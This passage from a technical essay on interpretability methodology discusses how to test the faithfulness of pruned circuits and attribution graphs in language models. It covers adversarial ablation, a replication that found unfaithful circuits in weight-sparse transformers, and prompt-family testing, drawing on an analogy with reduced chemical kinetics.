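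Passing the test isn't proof, either, because a gradient search may miss a harmful combination. A neural network verifier, by contrast, can rule out every harmful combination in a given range. For the decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model, longer searches found much larger errors. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the error with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Over a batch of texts, it rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. The 0.443 in the table came from a search of only four steps, so a longer search might have lowered it further.

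An unrestricted adversary can make a graph fail the test even when we would want to accept it. Suppose a model contains 1,000 circuits that it isn't using on the current prompt, each of which randomly adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to the output. Together they typically change the output by only about 0.3. But an adversary could remove all the negative ones, and the roughly 500 left would add about 5.

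To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same strengths for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate the decomposition. Noise that happens to add up on one text will usually not add up on the others. For a single prompt, they restrict the adversary to nodes involved in processing it and give the rest random strengths. They don't claim to know how much robustness is enough, and suggest basing the requirement on the ablations people might want to perform. This is sensible, but it means a published result should include the number of search steps and the restrictions on the adversary.

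### Readable but unfaithful circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The problem isn't limited to one method, as a dispute about another kind of model shows. Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero. Pruning these models on narrow tasks gave smaller circuits than pruning ordinary models, and people could understand the smaller circuits.

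A later replication confirmed most of this but also found signs that the circuits were unfaithful. In one task, the model completes phrases such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher changed the correct answers to nonsense, so that a female name required "when" and a male name required "is". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, so circuit size gives some information about faithfulness. But there was no reason for the original model to perform the nonsense task, so pruning must have created a computation that the model didn't use.

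The circuits for real tasks also misrepresented the original model. In the original model, an attention head attended from the end of the phrase to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and worked only because the remaining nodes responded almost exclusively to names. In another circuit, a node separated questions from statements, but it didn't do this in the original model.

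The clearest failure appeared when the prompts were changed. In sentences with two people, the circuit had to choose the pronoun that matched the person mentioned first. All the prompts used for pruning contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could also get the right answer by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the person mentioned second. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it a probability close to zero, evidently because they still chose the opposite gender to the person mentioned second.

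The replication doesn't present this as a case against weight-sparse training, since the fault may lie in the pruning algorithm, which can, for example, exploit normalisation. Removing nodes makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can produce a confident answer. Freezing the normalisation led to much larger circuits, which generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

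One response was to use random or adversarial partial ablation, which should also make it unnecessary to freeze the normalisation. Another concerned earlier findings that pruning can extract useful circuits even from networks with random weights. A critic replied that a large enough search will eventually find a working circuit by chance, and that this doesn't make real circuits uninformative. The critic is right, but also concedes that a working circuit isn't evidence of what the network was doing before the search. It is not yet known whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits when the pruning has to pass a stricter test.

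### Prompts have no agreed range

A serious objection to borrowing the chemists' tests is that prompts have no coordinates like those that describe a flame. A chemist can describe a flame's starting conditions by temperature, pressure and the composition of the mixture. Ten values each of temperature, pressure and fuel–air ratio make a grid of 1,000 simulations. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, and there is no obvious sense in which one sentence lies halfway between two others.

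It's true that no grid can cover all prompts, but chemists don't test all possible flames either. They choose a range that suits a particular engine, and in the petrol study, results for one blend of fuels didn't carry over to others. Researchers who simplify circuit graphs can likewise state the range before testing and report the worst error within it.

A *prompt family* is the most direct way to state a range. The researcher writes a template with slots, such as "The [person] [verb] [her/his] [object]", and lists the words allowed in each slot. Fifty people, fifty verbs and fifty objects would make 125,000 prompts, few enough to run them all through a small model. The templates should vary too. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for indirect object identification scored systematically higher when the names appeared in one order than in the other. An average over both orders would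 hide this difference.

Researchers can also set aside a random sample of prompts and test the graph on them after pruning. If the graph fails on a share p of the prompt family, the probability that it succeeds on all n sampled prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, 20 successes in a row therefore rule out only failure rates above about 14%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

Held-out prompts are usually more informative when rival explanations predict different outputs for them. Replacing "princess" with "lady" tested very little, because almost any explanation would predict "her" again. The same-gender sentences were a much better test, because the two possible rules predicted opposite answers.

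An attribution graph alone is not enough to make such predictions. It records how strongly one node influenced another on a given prompt, but not the function that computes one from the other, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out. To test the graph on a new prompt, a researcher has to either run the original model with everything outside the graph ablated or write down rules for calculating the nodes' values. Writing rules is more work but gives a stronger test, because the rules can also be wrong about intermediate values.

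Combining graphs from several prompts requires a test of its own. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of nodes that explain prompts x₁ and x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues want the combined set to work on both:

$$f(x_1 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_1 \mid S_1), \qquad f(x_2 \mid S_1 \cup S_2) \approx f(x_2 \mid S_2)$$

where f is the output of the model when only those nodes remain. This rules out a collection of graphs that each fit one prompt but interfere with one another. A researcher could check it for the princess graph and the corresponding graph for "The prince lost his crown", which share 95 nodes.

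The condition doesn't cover prompts that combine two mechanisms, and the petrol study illustrates how much such a gap can matter. When Niemeyer and Sung merged their separate reductions for the three fuels, the worst error in ignition delay for the mixture was 100.7%, compared with less than 29% for the 301-species network. Restoring eight missing reactions between toluene and the other fuels reduced the worst error to 30.5%. A family of prompts should therefore include some that need both mechanisms at once.

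Worst-case search can find some of the failures that sampling misses. Bushnaq and colleagues search over ablations on fixed prompts, but researchers could also search over the words in a prompt template, repeatedly changing one to increase the difference between the graph's prediction and the model's output. Any failure would be a specific sentence that others could check. Finding none would be weaker evidence, and only about the chosen family of prompts.

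For fuels with many components, Niemeyer and Sung suggest replacing the single reduced network with an adaptive method that creates a new small network during the simulation whenever conditions change. Attribution graphs already resemble this, because researchers build a new one for every prompt. Researchers therefore don't have to define a range, unless someone uses the graph to explain how the model handles other prompts.
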